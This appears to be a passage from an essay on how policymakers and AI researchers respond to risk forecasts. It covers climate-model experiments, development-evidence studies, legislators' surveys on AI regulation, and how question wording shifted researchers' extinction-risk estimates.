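Policymakers shifted their beliefs further toward the forecasts when they saw the individual models' estimates as well as the overall statistical range than when they saw only the range. This may be because separate estimates show how many models agree, which a range does not show.

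Bosetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with European MBA students. The students started with beliefs similar to the policymakers', but ended closer to the forecasts and responded much the same way to every format. A designer who tested the graphs only on students would have concluded that the format didn't matter.

*Climate change*, a news item from IÉSEG, a French business school that took part in the research, says forecasts affected policymakers less than they affected "the informed general public". That public consisted of MBA students, who are probably more used to statistics than most people, so the comparison doesn't show whether negotiators are more stubborn than ordinary citizens.

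Negotiators may have had good reason to resist the models. Warming by 2100 depends on governments as well as physics, and negotiators may reasonably think they understand governments better than climate modellers do. Prior knowledge of the models' results does not seem to explain their resistance, because their initial beliefs were no closer to the forecasts than the students' were.

### Good news, margins of error and tax letters

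At World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops on evaluating development programmes, the economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied how policymakers, aid workers and researchers revise their beliefs. They found that participants gave good news more weight than bad news, a bias the economists call asymmetric optimism.

Participants also gave too little weight to uncertainty, a bias Vivalt and Coville call variance neglect. An estimate that a programme raises school attendance by 10 points should change someone's mind much more if the margin of error is 2 points than if it is 10. If officials treat the two results almost alike, the ranges that pandemic modellers publish may do little to restrain them, even if publishing those ranges only slightly reduces trust in the modellers.

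The asymmetric optimism in these experiments may not carry over to risk reports. It could be a bigger problem there, since risk reports are nearly all bad news, but good news in the experiments meant that a programme worked, and people who run such programmes have a particular reason to hope for that. An official whose department would gain money and staff from a new danger might instead give more weight to bad news.

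Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and two other economists studied how research information affects policy in experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluation studies, and they changed their beliefs when they received the results. They valued larger studies more but on average did not distinguish between research from rich and poor countries.

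In another experiment, the economists told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters. The result is unusually good evidence that research can change what elected politicians do, because the experiment measured policy rather than questionnaire answers.

The mayors' preference for large samples seems to conflict with variance neglect, although a sample size may be easier to understand than a margin of error. The bigger problem in applying the Brazilian result to risk reports is that the policies differ in how easy they are to adopt. Reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and offend few voters, whereas Gladstone wanted Congress to make some AI training illegal. An official could believe the whole report and still see no way to achieve that.

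### How party affects the message and the messenger

Around the time of the email experiment, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff also surveyed state legislators about AI (*How New Issues Become Polarized*). Only about 2% of those invited took part. The 129 responses came from legislative offices, so some may reflect the views of staff. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

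Most legislators in both parties were concerned about AI's risks, but the parties differed on regulation. When asked in the survey to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight or industry self-regulation.

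Jacobson and colleagues also asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did, while Democrats ranked intergovernmental bodies and academics higher, and probably the federal government too. But on AI's ethical and social effects, both parties ranked academics second on average.

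These rankings, like the mixed reactions to Gladstone's State Department connection, suggest that a sponsor's name could help a report with one party and harm it with the other. A report from an international panel might start with an advantage among Democrats. But the legislators ranked categories rather than judging an actual report, and a Republican who distrusts the United Nations in general might still accept a particular finding.

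Jacobson and colleagues also examined four debates over AI laws. One was in Idaho in 2019, over a bill on software that assesses criminal defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. Opponents replied that this was speculative and that the existing bail system was already unfair. The bill's Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, then stressed transparency, saying "we need to see inside the black box". The legislature passed an amended bill unanimously.

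The bill changed along with its framing, so the new frame may have been less successful than it looks. The amendment removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias and left only public access to information about it. Some legislators may have voted for the bill because it was weaker rather than because of the better argument. Crediting the frame for those votes would confuse framing with content, which Scheufele and Tewksbury complained about.

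In Colorado, a 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI passed on a party-line vote after testimony from industry and consumer groups but no academics. A year later, six academics supported a bill to limit facial recognition, and it won more Republican votes. The academics may have helped, but the bills also concerned different industries and faced different kinds of opponents. The insurance bill's opponents were companies that used AI, while the facial recognition bill's opponents represented AI developers.

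### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected county, municipal and township officials. The first, in spring 2022, had 524 respondents. The second, about six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, had 504.

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI: all officials | 56% | 74% |
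| Government should regulate AI: Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI: Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall impact by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall impact by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Republican support for regulation rose by 25 points and Democratic support by 9, which narrowed the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16. Each survey included just under 300 Republicans, so the margin of error for their rise is about 8 points, and the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Democratic rise only just exceeds its own margin of error.

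ChatGPT is an obvious possible cause, but Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out others. The second survey ran from 9 May to 20 June 2023, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement about extinction on 30 May. Comparing officials who answered before and after that date would give only a rough test of the statement's effect, because late respondents may differ from early ones.

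Democratic and Republican officials had similar expectations about most of AI's effects but, like the state legislators, disagreed more about what to do. A risk report that made Republican officials more worried would therefore not necessarily bring them closer to Democrats on policy.

In the two surveys combined, 52% of local officials said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% said they did. But 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make AI policy in the next few years, so they may have had little reason to read a report about it.

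Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous poll that 40 members of Ohio's General Assembly answered in March 2026. Among Democrats, 73% wanted federal regulation of AI and 7% preferred state regulation. Among Republicans, 28% wanted federal regulation, 40% preferred state regulation and 8% wanted no regulation.

Those percentages fit 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans exactly, so the 8% who wanted no regulation were two people. The sample is too small to show whether the shift that Hatz and colleagues found among Republicans has lasted, and the question was different. The answers suggest that these legislators disagreed more about which level of government should regulate AI than about whether any should. Some readers might therefore reject a report that recommends a new federal agency, even if they would have accepted the same rules from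 their own state.

Foreign policy experts seem pessimistic that governments will act effectively on AI. The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 of them what they expected by 2035. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with the technology. Fear-appeal theory would predict that such doubts make them less likely to act on a warning, but nobody appears to have tested this on experts.

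### How a question changes AI researchers' answers

AI researchers both write and read risk reports, and their survey answers often become evidence in the next report. In 2023, 2,778 researchers answered a survey by AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI. Different groups received different questions about extinction.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
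| How likely are future AI advances to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
| How likely is this within the next 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14% |
| How likely is human inability to control future advanced AI systems to cause the same outcome? | 661 | 10% | 19% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the probability in the last row cannot logically be higher than the one in the first. Yet the median in the last row was twice as high. Naming a cause may have helped people imagine the disaster. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky found that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a general statement that includes it.

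The doubling of the median exaggerates the effect, since the mean rose by only 3 points. Many people answer such questions with round numbers like 5% or 10%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. But the difference is probably not due to chance, because AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which mostly repeated questions from 2016, also found medians of 5% and 10% when it asked about extinction.

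Another question in the 2023 survey produced lower estimates. Researchers were asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, meaning AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run effects, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example of the worst. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, although that category could also include disasters that leave humanity in control of a ruined world. People who also have to assign probabilities to good outcomes may assign less to bad ones.

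Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The writer of a risk report could therefore truthfully say that either a minority or a small majority of researchers held this view, depending on whether the sponsor wanted to calm readers or alarm them.

The choice also affects later research. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a study that asked 241 AI models the general question in the first row and compared their answers with the researchers'. If the study had used the loss-of-control question, the human benchmark would have been a median of 10% instead of 5%.

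Some experts object to the survey questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take its survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says many of the questions come from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He has a point, because asking for the probability of extinction implies that it is worth estimating, though respondents could still answer zero.

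Refusals like Dietterich's could matter more than the wording. About 14% of the invited researchers took part. If the other 86% would have given an average estimate of 5% on the general question, the average for everyone would be

0.14 × 16% + 0.86 × 5% ≈ 6.5%,

well under half of the published mean. Nobody knows what the others would have said, and people who worry about AI may also be too busy to answer. But a high number of respondents does not solve this problem if those who disagree with the questions are less likely to take part.

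A survey's sponsor could also affect who takes part. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) describes a survey of policymakers, military planners and technical experts that covered, among other things, the probability of losing control of AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on that risk, partnered in the project and supported it. A military planner who knows the institute's views might decline for the same reason Dietterich did, while one who shares them might be glad to take part.

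Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Like agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement, this result reflects views about policy rather than estimates of the danger. The figure also combines support for slowing with support for stopping, which Quinnipiac's poll of the public kept separate.
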